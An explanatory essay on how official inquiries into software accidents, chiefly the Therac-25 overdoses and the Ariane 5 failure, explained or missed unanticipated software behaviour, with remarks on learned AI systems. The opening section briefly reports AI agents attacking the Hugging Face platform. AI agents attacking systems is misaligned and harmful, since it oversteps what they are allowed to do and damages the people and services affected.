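# What official inquiries into software disasters missed about software behaviour, and which gaps would recur with learned AI systems

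## How accident inquiries find causes, and why software is hard for them

An official inquiry is an investigation of an accident by a public body, or by a board that a public body or an operator appoints, that ends in a report on causes. Software has figured in such inquiries for about forty years. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators of such accidents encounter unanticipated behaviour, which is anything a system does that its makers did not foresee. How well they explain it depends partly on who they are, what the law requires of them, and how they think accidents happen.

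### Who investigates

In transport, a standing safety board usually investigates accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, every country must have an investigating authority separate from its aviation regulator. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative with advisers, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The American board, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, and the police or the FBI take the lead if the event turns out to be a crime, as the NTSB explains in *The Investigative Process*.

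The loss of a rocket or spacecraft is more often investigated by a board set up for that one event. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left Milstar, an $800 million military communications satellite, in a useless orbit because somebody had typed a filter constant into the flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson credits the investigators with looking beyond the typing error and blaming the whole process of development, testing and quality assurance that had let it through.

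Regulators learn of accidents through a steady flow of reports about products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* reports that in 192 of those, the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first release. Manufacturers also run their own reviews. Courts ask who is liable, which is a different question from why the accident happened, and they mostly get the evidence late. The Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* describes how families' lawyers are not part of the investigating team and receive the factual record afterwards.

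### Probable cause and its rivals

A probable cause is an investigating body's formal statement of what caused an accident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB may name one or more probable causes, and it does not investigate accidents to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. Other agencies may investigate the same accident but have no part in deciding the probable cause. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, decide it by vote.

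Pilots have long disliked naming causes in accident reports. Their international federation, IFALPA, complains in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that a report may run to hundreds of pages but the press will read only the paragraph headed "causes", which makes the accident look like the result of a few easily avoided errors. IFALPA wants reports to list "contributing factors" instead. Argentina, Australia, Brazil and several other countries already avoid the word "cause".

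The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counts an event or condition as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The last test lets investigators work backwards from one factor to the next. Under the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, they must show both that the factor existed and that it had an influence, and "probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more. If they lack the evidence to show this, they list the factor under a weaker heading, "other factor that increased risk", which the bureau warns does not mean it played no part. A suspected software fault that left no trace could easily be listed under this heading.

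### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees, so it designates outside organisations as parties to an investigation, such as the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the unions. The NTSB describes this arrangement in *The Party System*. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, is entitled to take part; the NTSB invites the other parties, and lawyers may not serve. NTSB investigators chair working groups in which the parties' engineers help to gather facts and then check the group's factual report. The parties may then file a proposed cause in the public record, but *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) stresses that the NTSB alone analyses the facts and decides the cause. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* allows for more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties.

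An aircraft maker that supplies experts to an inquiry into its own aircraft has an interest in the result. *Safety in the Skies*, a study by the think tank RAND (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system works well under most circumstances despite inherent conflicts of interest. It also urged the NTSB to write a fuller statement of causation. The Congressional Research Service (2006) later reported continuing concern about companies lobbying over the wording of findings, and a proposal from some experts that the board seek help from government laboratories and universities.

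Investigators probably depend on the maker even more when they examine software. Any competent metallurgist can examine a broken bolt, but to examine a flight computer's program, investigators need the source code, the maker's test equipment and people who know why the program was written as it was, most of whom work for the maker. The NTSB can subpoena the code, but that doesn't give its investigators the familiarity that comes from working with it for ten years.

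### Worn metal and code

Leveson argues that most causal analysis in engineering treats an accident as a chain of events, each necessary for the next. Investigators work backwards from the accident, but the model does not specify where to stop. In practice, they tend to stop at an event that looks familiar, breaks a rule, has a known remedy or is politically acceptable. They often stop at human error because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person.

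Her example is the American shootdown of friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone. It left out that the operation's commander had exempted helicopters from this requirement to deal with a different safety problem, so the pilots were following orders.

A chain of events explains a cracked bolt well enough. The bolt held for years and then failed, the fracture surface shows fatigue, and the remedy is better steel or a second bolt beside the first. Engineers call this component failure, which means that a part stops doing what its specification requires.

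According to FDA guidance, software does not wear out, and the vast majority of its problems originate in design and development. These are design errors, in which a part does what its makers built it to do, but that behaviour turns out to be wrong for the situation. A program also takes different paths for different inputs, so a defect can go unnoticed for years until an input triggers the path it is on, with no vibration or hairline crack to give warning. Investigators may find nothing when they examine the software after an accident, because it is exactly as it was when delivered.

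Spares also help less with software than with hardware. Two bolts seldom crack in the same minute, but two copies of a program have the same faults and fail together when given the same inputs. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write separate programs and let the majority decide. This is appealing because if three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, all three fail together on only one in a billion.

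Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the "independently". Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification, each to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. If the programs fail with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, independence gives the chance that none fails on a given case as

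P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that two or more programs fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. At the failure rates in the experiment, that gives about 126 cases in the million. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one, at least two students checked for only one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, that put three points on a straight line. Students wrote the programs, which were short, none much over 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve reliability less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless. The question is relevant again because language models have made code easier to write, and people have begun to experiment with producing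 many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports.

### System accidents

A system accident comes from the interaction of parts, each of which may be working as specified. The term is from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal* attributes the danger to two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble spreads before anybody can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine, and in that sense the accident is normal, though rare. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, each of which the staff could easily have handled alone. The instruments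 gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

In a hypothetical cold store for vaccines, a door sensor sticks at "open", and the controller turns off the fans, as designed, to avoid blowing cold air into the corridor. That same afternoon, a technician has muted the temperature alarm to change its battery, and the stock spoils within the hour. It would have survived if the sensor had worked, or if the alarm had sounded and brought someone to the store.

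Perrow does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because he attributes them to large, avoidable mistakes. His critics think he is too pessimistic about the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that he considers only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity, and overlooks simpler, more loosely coupled designs that remove hazards. They also note, more importantly for software, that his accidents start from failures, whereas parts that have not failed can also combine dangerously.

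Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from constraints instead of a chain of events. Constraints are statements of what must never happen, or must always hold, for the system to stay safe. An accident means that the system did not enforce one of them, and the investigator asks why at every level, from the machinery up through the company to the regulator. A controller, human or automatic, needs the right goal, the means to act on it, an accurate model of what it controls, and feedback to keep that model up to date.

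Suppose the exit barrier in a car park drops four seconds after a car's front wheels cross a sensor, and drivers pay at a machine just past that sensor. A software update adds a printed receipt, so paying now takes six seconds and the barrier comes down on a car's roof. Nothing broke, and both devices meet their specifications. The constraint was that the barrier must not fall while a car is under it, but the barrier received no feedback about whether a car was there, and its timing relied on the assumption that four seconds is enough. Investigators using STAMP would also ask why nobody told the barrier's supplier about the update, and whether the attendants had any way to report near misses.

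An analyst who applies the method after an inquiry can only work with what the inquiry chose to collect. In her own analysis of the Milstar loss, Leveson had to reconstruct who controlled whom from the official report, and she admits that some of the details may be wrong.

### Three sources of unanticipated behaviour

A hidden coding fault is the easiest software problem to investigate. An investigator who has the code and the right inputs can reproduce the behaviour, which means making the system repeat it under controlled conditions, and can find the line where somebody wrote a wrong instruction.

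When a failure comes from an interaction between parts that each work, no single line of code is at fault. The barrier's program would pass any review that looked at the barrier alone. This is emergent behaviour, which appears only when parts, programs or agents interact, so investigators cannot find it by searching any one of them.

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from parameters adjusted on data or rewards, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The parameters are numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. In training, the system produces an output, and a procedure measures how far it falls short of the desired output or how much reward it earns. The procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have done better. After many rounds, the system does the task. People choose the data, the reward and the procedure, but they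 don't choose the rule the system ends up following, and often nobody knows what it is.

Suppose a company trains a camera system to pick out fragile parcels, and nearly every fragile parcel in the training pictures has a red sticker. The system may come to respond to red, and send a crate of glasses without a sticker down the fast chute. An investigator can easily reproduce this error but will find it harder to explain, because the program that runs the parameters has no fault in it and no single parameter stands for "red". The explanation has to come from the training pictures and from experiments on the finished system, and an inquiry that asks only for the source code will get neither. The three sources can also overlap, since the result can be emergent as well as learned when several learned systems interact.

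### What counts as missed

Any inquiry has blind spots, kinds of cause that its methods, remit or evidence made it unlikely to find. A cause's absence from a report does not by itself show that the investigators missed it. The omission counts as a gap only if they did not look for an available fact, found it but did not follow it up, or could not pursue it because it lay outside their remit. In the last case, whoever set the remit is responsible. Information about the commander's radio exemption in the 1994 shootdown was available, since an independent account of the accident included it. Leveson does not establish whether the official investigators never asked about the exemption or knew about it and left it out.

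All such judgements suffer from hindsight. Dekker writes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that an investigator almost certainly knows more about the accident than the people caught up in it did. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas release. They returned after the release, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. He also points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, though nobody has checked how many plants with both conditions run without trouble.

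Critics of inquiries can make the same mistake. Someone reading a 1980s report today has decades of later research, and often court documents that the investigators never saw. A fair critic asks what the investigators could have found with the access and knowledge they had at the time.

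## Therac-25: each overdose explained by a single fault

No accident board investigated the Therac-25's six overdoses, which took place at four hospitals between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that made the machine, did most of the investigating. Hospital physicists also ran tests, and American and Canadian regulators assessed what AECL sent them. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, later reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

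### A machine that relied on its software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the beam. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. It also had a "field-light" position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall and the beam itself was supposed to stay off.

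AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the equipment was not in place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One person wrote the program over several years, starting from code for an even older machine.

The machine stopped often. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset it completely, but after a "treatment pause" she could press P to proceed, up to five times in a row. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

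AECL had done a fault tree analysis in March 1983. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works down through the events that could combine to cause it, each with a probability. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors are caused only by faulty hardware, stray particles or electromagnetic noise.

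The fault tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, with no justification for either number. The analysis treated the computer as a physical part that could break, so these probabilities did not cover programming errors.

### Hospitals told that an overdose was impossible

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman at the Kennestone cancer centre in Marietta, Georgia, felt a red-hot sensation during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A normal single dose is about 200. Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it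 could not.

Nobody investigated further. The hospital had no printed record of the treatment because the printout feature was turned off. The patient sued in November 1985. AECL later wrote to the FDA that the lawsuit reached it in March 1986 and that before then it had received no report of the accident, only "some rather odd questions" from Still.

The next overdose came on 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed P, as operators normally did. The operator pressed it four times, with the same result each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

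This time AECL did investigate, but its engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected that one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position had failed briefly. They wired in the error conditions they thought such a failure would produce, and found weaknesses in the design. A single broken switch line could give the computer an ambiguous position, and the plunger that locked the turntable could extend when the turntable was far from its correct position. AECL redesigned the switch logic to tolerate the failure of any one switch.

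AECL then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, but admitted in its final report to the FDA on the accident that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause" and could only suspect one. Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the chance of a microswitch failing, typically about one in 100,000, combined with the other interlocks. If an accident now requires one more unlikely failure, the calculated risk falls by about that factor. But the calculation is only valid if a switch failure put the turntable in the wrong position. The engineers had shown how the machine would behave after a switch failure by wiring one in, but this was not evidence that a switch had failed in Hamilton.

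Two outside reviews recommended measures that would have helped whatever the cause. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic advised adding a potentiometer, a sensor to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Gordon Symonds, of Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau, criticised both the hardware and the software and wanted dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment, so that operators could not press P to resume. In November 1985 the bureau asked AECL for these changes and for an independent interlock on the turntable. AECL reduced the number of retries from five to three but did not install the interlock.

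In December 1985, after AECL had modified the Therac-25 at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State and claimed to have improved it, the machine injured a patient there, leaving a striped red burn on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays that shaped the beam, but they had thrown them away by the time they realised the burn was abnormal. They also X-rayed the heating pad she slept with, but its wires did not match the stripes.

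When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury and said there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned, given an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

### Reproducing Malfunction 54

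On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and its display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P to proceed. The patient, who died five months later, was trying to get off the table after the first shock when the second one hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

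The low reading was false because the concentrated beam had saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose. An enormous overdose therefore looked like an underdose, and operators usually responded to an underdose by giving more.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, asked whether there had been other overexposures, and by his account AECL said it knew of none. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an outside engineering firm checked and found none. The centre put the machine back into use on 7 April.

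Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake, and the machine burned another patient, this time on the face. He died within three weeks. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. After many attempts they reproduced Malfunction 54 and discovered that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to get the message at will. AECL's engineer also failed to reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

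AECL now had a sequence of keystrokes that would cause an overdose, so it could no longer say that one was impossible, and it could look for the code responsible. Finding that sequence at Tyler had depended on an operator who remembered what she had typed and a physicist who was willing to believe her. Investigators of some later accidents, such as Toyota's cases of unintended acceleration and Qantas Flight 72, never found inputs that reproduced the failure.

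Others could now test their own machines. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. He found that certain ways of editing on the console set off the same software fault that had killed two people in Tyler, Texas. Protective circuits on the older Therac-20 stopped the beam from coming on, so the fault was only a nuisance there.

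### Eight seconds

The Therac-25's computer ran several tasks at once, and they exchanged information through shared variables, places in memory that more than one task can read or change. Such a program can have a race condition, in which the result depends on which task acts first. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, notes that the program had no real way to synchronise its tasks apart from those variables.

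When the operator entered a mode and an energy, the keyboard task stored them as a two-byte code. One task used the low-order byte to position the turntable. A data-entry routine used the high-order byte to look up the beam's settings, then called another routine to set the bending magnets. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.

The program had several magnets to set, so it ran a delay routine several times while setting them. During each delay it should have checked whether the operator was editing the prescription. But it checked only if a particular flag was on, and the routine turned that flag off at the end of its first run. The program then ignored any edits made during the rest of the eight seconds.

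If the operator changed X-ray to electron during this time, the screen showed the new mode and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, which used a much stronger current. The program did not check whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

The program also ended data entry too early. It set a "data entry complete" variable when the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, and the variable stayed set if the operator moved back up to correct something. Once it was set, the data-entry routine passed control to the next stage, even if the operator was still editing. AECL's repair kept the bending-magnet flag on until all the magnets were set, and added a variable to show when the cursor had left the bottom line.

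To trigger the fault, a tester would have had to complete a prescription, go back, change the mode and return to the bottom line within eight seconds. Someone learning the system or working through a list of test cases would rarely be that quick, but an operator who entered prescriptions every day could be. The danger probably grew as the staff became more skilled. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

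AECL had also done less testing than it appeared to claim. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL put nearly all of its testing effort into the complete machine and did little separate testing of the software.

### Every 256th pass

On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total. The operator moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment and then used a "set" command to return it to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready" although the turntable was still in the field-light position. The operator turned on the beam, the machine paused, and he pressed P. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads, and he died in April.

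The program ran a set-up test several hundred times while the machine was being prepared for a single treatment. Each run added 1 to a variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong, but the program skipped this check whenever Class3 was zero.

Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. After n passes from zero it therefore held

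n mod 256,

the remainder when n is divided by 256. On the 256th pass it went from 255 back to 0, as a car's odometer returns to zeros. The operator gave the "set" command at just that moment, so nothing checked the turntable and the full beam struck the mirror. The program never needed to count the passes at all. AECL's repair was to give Class3 the same nonzero value each time.

Ordinary tests would have shown the check working on 255 of every 256 passes. Even a tester who hit the remaining pass would have seen nothing wrong if the turntable was already in the right place. Ed Miller, an FDA official, concluded in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator acting at a precise moment, and that designers had to keep such errors from having catastrophic results. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident.

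AECL's engineers could not reproduce this overdose either. The hospital's physicist exposed a film with the turntable in the field-light position, and it seemed to match the film that the operator had accidentally left under the patient. This was good physical evidence that the turntable had been in that position during the overdose. AECL checked the hardware for a week before it examined the software and found the counter. Leveson and Turner consider the counter a fairly well established explanation, though nobody could observe the moment when the operator gave the command.

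The discovery also cast doubt on the earlier diagnosis of the Hamilton accident. Miller thought the same thing had probably happened there and that the microswitch recall had not solved the problem. Leveson and Turner treat this as speculation. They agree that software was probably involved in Hamilton, but say that nobody can determine which errors caused the Kennestone, Hamilton and first Yakima accidents.

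### Reports that nobody joined up

By the end of February 1986, AECL had received Still's question, word of an injury in Hamilton and a letter from Yakima about a striped burn. According to Still, it had also received official notice of the Kennestone lawsuit. Together these should have made AECL suspicious of a machine of which only eleven had been installed, even if any one of them might have had an innocent explanation. FDA investigators found that the company had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents.

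Nobody else could put the reports together. American law required manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but did not require hospitals to report anything until Congress changed it in 1990. The FDA and the Canadian bureau knew something had gone wrong in Hamilton, but Therac-25 users said nobody had told them a patient had been hurt. In August 1985, AECL wrote to four American users asking them to check the machine by eye, but did not mention an injury.

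The Yakima staff could not reasonably have done much more. They had no access to the code, and AECL had assured them that there had been no other accidents. AECL is harder to excuse because it had the information and failed to follow it up.

After the Tyler accidents, users formed a group and began to exchange information. At their first meeting, they complained about how little AECL told them. At another meeting, in March 1987, they went through all six accidents with AECL and the regulators, and according to Symonds everyone agreed in a single day on what to do. Even then, AECL refused to release the source code and said the computer had too little memory to keep an audit trail, a record of what the program had done.

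A record of the program's internal state would have helped in Hamilton. In a machine of this kind, the turntable can end up in the wrong place because a sensor sends wrong information, the software issues a wrong command, or a motor fails to carry out a correct one. Without such a record, investigators can always blame a brief hardware failure, and Leveson and Turner argue that the Hamilton investigators did so.

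### What the regulators did with their powers

Before the Therac-25 went on sale, the FDA required only a pre-market notification, not approval. In such a notification, a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Once a defect was known, however, AECL needed the FDA's approval for its plan to correct it, and the agency used this power well.

The FDA received its first reports of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. On 15 April 1986, AECL sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May, it declared the machine defective and made AECL write to its customers again.

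AECL's first plan, in June, included a repair for the editing fault and a new circuit to shut off the beam after a single high pulse. The FDA asked how the program had been developed, how the repaired parts would interact with the rest, and how AECL would test them. AECL first replied that no single test plan existed. In November, FDA physicists and engineers visited AECL's factory to assess the machine, according to the Online Ethics Center. FDA reviewers kept sending the plan back. One of them later noticed that test results appeared to show that the editing repair did not work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

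The second Yakima accident happened during this correspondence. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but nobody had yet installed them. The regulators had let hospitals use the machine under interim instructions for nine months, and in hindsight that was too long. At the time they had to weigh the risk against the loss of a cancer treatment, and they knew of one fault that AECL had told users how to avoid.

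In February 1987 the FDA changed its approach. In an internal memo, one of its directors acknowledged that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and doubted that the faults found so far were the only ones. The FDA told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and the Canadian authorities did the same. The FDA also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan, in July 1987, included the interlock, the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier, and the circuit that shut off the beam independently of the software.

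AECL was also more cautious in its later safety analysis, for which it hired an outside consultant to inspect critical parts of the code. The consultant found no faulty path in the functions that controlled scanning and energy selection, but could not be very confident that none existed, because the code was complex and time was short. AECL added interlocks for both functions.

### The case against fixing one fault at a time

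Earlier accounts of the accidents mostly blamed a software error and looked no further. Leveson and Turner argue that this was dangerous because it encouraged people to believe that repairing the latest fault had made the machine safe. "There is always another software bug," they write. If software error were the cause, engineers could prevent such accidents only by writing perfect programs or keeping software out of dangerous machines. Leveson and Turner reject both conclusions as too pessimistic.

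Leveson and Turner's best evidence that a single fault did not explain the overdoses is the Therac-20. It had the same editing fault, but its interlocks kept the beam off, so the fault could kill only in a machine from which AECL had removed those interlocks. They also blame AECL's failure to follow up reports, its overconfidence in software, its unrealistic risk figures and what they presume were poor programming practices. They think most accidents are system accidents, which arise from interactions among several components and activities.

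The history of the repairs supports them, with one complication. AECL had installed the microswitch modifications at Yakima before the first overdose there, so they had not made the machine safe. But the changes planned after Tyler had not yet been installed when the second Yakima overdose happened. Repairing the editing fault would not have corrected the counter, which was in another part of the program. If AECL's manager was right that the whole package of changes would have prevented the accident, the protection must have come from its more general safeguards, presumably the circuit that cut off the beam after one high pulse. AECL still had to repair both faults, but only a safeguard of that kind could protect patients from a fault that nobody had found yet.

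Leveson and Turner's reconstruction has gaps. AECL kept its software design confidential, the programmer left the company in 1986, and the lawsuit in which lawyers hoped to question him was settled before they could. Leveson and Turner had to rely on AECL's own description of the editing fault, which they say leaves some questions unanswered, and they inferred most of what they say about the company's management and quality control. In her later account, *Medical Devices*, Leveson attributes these gaps to the lack of any official investigation. A board with the power to demand the code and interview the programmer might have found out why AECL trusted the software so much.

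Their article became one of the best-known studies of a software accident. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) returned to the subject in *The Therac-25* and asked how far safety-critical systems had come. She found that many hardware engineers, and some software engineers, still had great confidence in software. She also found that where machines still had hardware backups, software often controlled those too.

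## Ariane 5 and the Mars losses: reports that stopped at the faulty code

The Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Within days, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an official board of inquiry, which the Therac-25 accidents never had. The mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions chaired the nine-member board, which had the telemetry, the wreckage and the source code. It finished its report in about five weeks and left little doubt about what the software had done. Engineers then argued for years over whether the failure was a software fault.

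### How the rocket lost its guidance

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traced the explosion to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The main computer uses this data to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that the main computer could switch to the second if the first failed.

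Before launch, an alignment function in the unit finds the vertical and true north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. The designers of earlier Ariane rockets let this function run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch crew could resume the countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Crews used this feature once, in 1989.

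Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the function, but its engineers reused the Ariane 4 software almost unchanged. The function therefore kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Its results were meaningless by then, because it treated the rocket's movement as sensor error.

One of these results was the horizontal bias, or BH, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different patterns. Half of them stand for negative numbers, so the range runs from

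−2¹⁵ = −32,768 to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The board published no values for BH, but a simplified calculation shows the effect. If BH rose steadily from zero at lift-off and passed 32,767 after 30 seconds, when the units failed, it gained about 1,092 every second. At a fifth of that rate, BH on Ariane 4 would have reached only about 8,700 when the alignment function switched off after 40 seconds. On Ariane 5 it would have reached about 43,700 by then, which is too large for a signed 16-bit integer.

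Converting a number above 32,767 caused an exception, an error that interrupts the program. The programmers had written no code to handle this one, so the unit followed its general rule for exceptions, which was to report a failure, save the details to memory and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first, 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, and the main computer could not switch to the backup because it had already shut down.

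The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern of bits. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. The boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket, as designed.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Searchers recovered both units near the launch site, and investigators read the error details from the units' memory. They needed the wreckage because the rocket could transmit such details only for the unit that failed first. Engineers also ran the unit's software on the ground with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. AECL's engineers never reproduced the failure behind the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton.

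### Planning only for hardware to break

The engineers' analysis had found seven variables that could cause an error of this kind. They did not protect every conversion because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the unit's computing capacity. They protected four of the variables and left three, including BH, unprotected because they believed that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of BH on Ariane 4.

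The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against trajectory data. Contractors at several levels had jointly decided which variables to protect, and had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

As a result, the supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight also left out the real units. Engineers had planned to include them but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified and partly because the simulator could not produce precise enough signals. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. It would have accepted less precision to test the whole system, and it concluded that a test with the real units could have detected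 the fault.

The board most sharply criticised the rule that any exception must stop the processor. The overflow need not have destroyed the rocket, since the unit could have kept sending its best estimate. The designers chose a shutdown because the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and use the other. But the overflow came from a design error present in both units, so both shut down even though their hardware was working.

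Engineers on the programme had also assumed that software was correct until shown to be at fault. The board wanted them to assume it was faulty until the best current methods had demonstrated that it was correct. The first of its 14 recommendations was to switch off the alignment function after lift-off. The board also asked for a review of every hidden assumption about the values a program might receive, and for outside reviewers who would examine the substance of an argument rather than just check that verification had been done.

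### The question the board left open

The Ariane board looked well beyond the line of code, to the specification, the tests and the culture behind them. It stopped asking why when it reached the agreement to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls that agreement a "very strange decision" and notes that the board gave no reason for it.

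She also found almost nothing in the report about who was responsible for safety or how the partners shared information. In its last recommendation, the board called for more transparent cooperation and clear authority, which suggests that it had seen problems with both.

The board's terms of reference covered the causes of the failure, the suitability of the tests, and corrective action, so it was free to ask. But five weeks was a short time to question several companies about decisions made years earlier. In its public report, the board mentioned the agreement but did not follow it up. It also wrote a second, restricted report, which included its analysis of how the programme developed software, so some of what Leveson looked for may be there.

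### A software fault or a systems fault?

The board formally blamed "specification and design errors in the software". *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) argued that this diagnosis was wrong. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought the programmers had done what they were asked to do. Their conversion procedure was correct but had too little room to store its result. How large BH can become depends on how the rocket flies, and the engineers in charge of the whole system should have worked that out and told the programmers.

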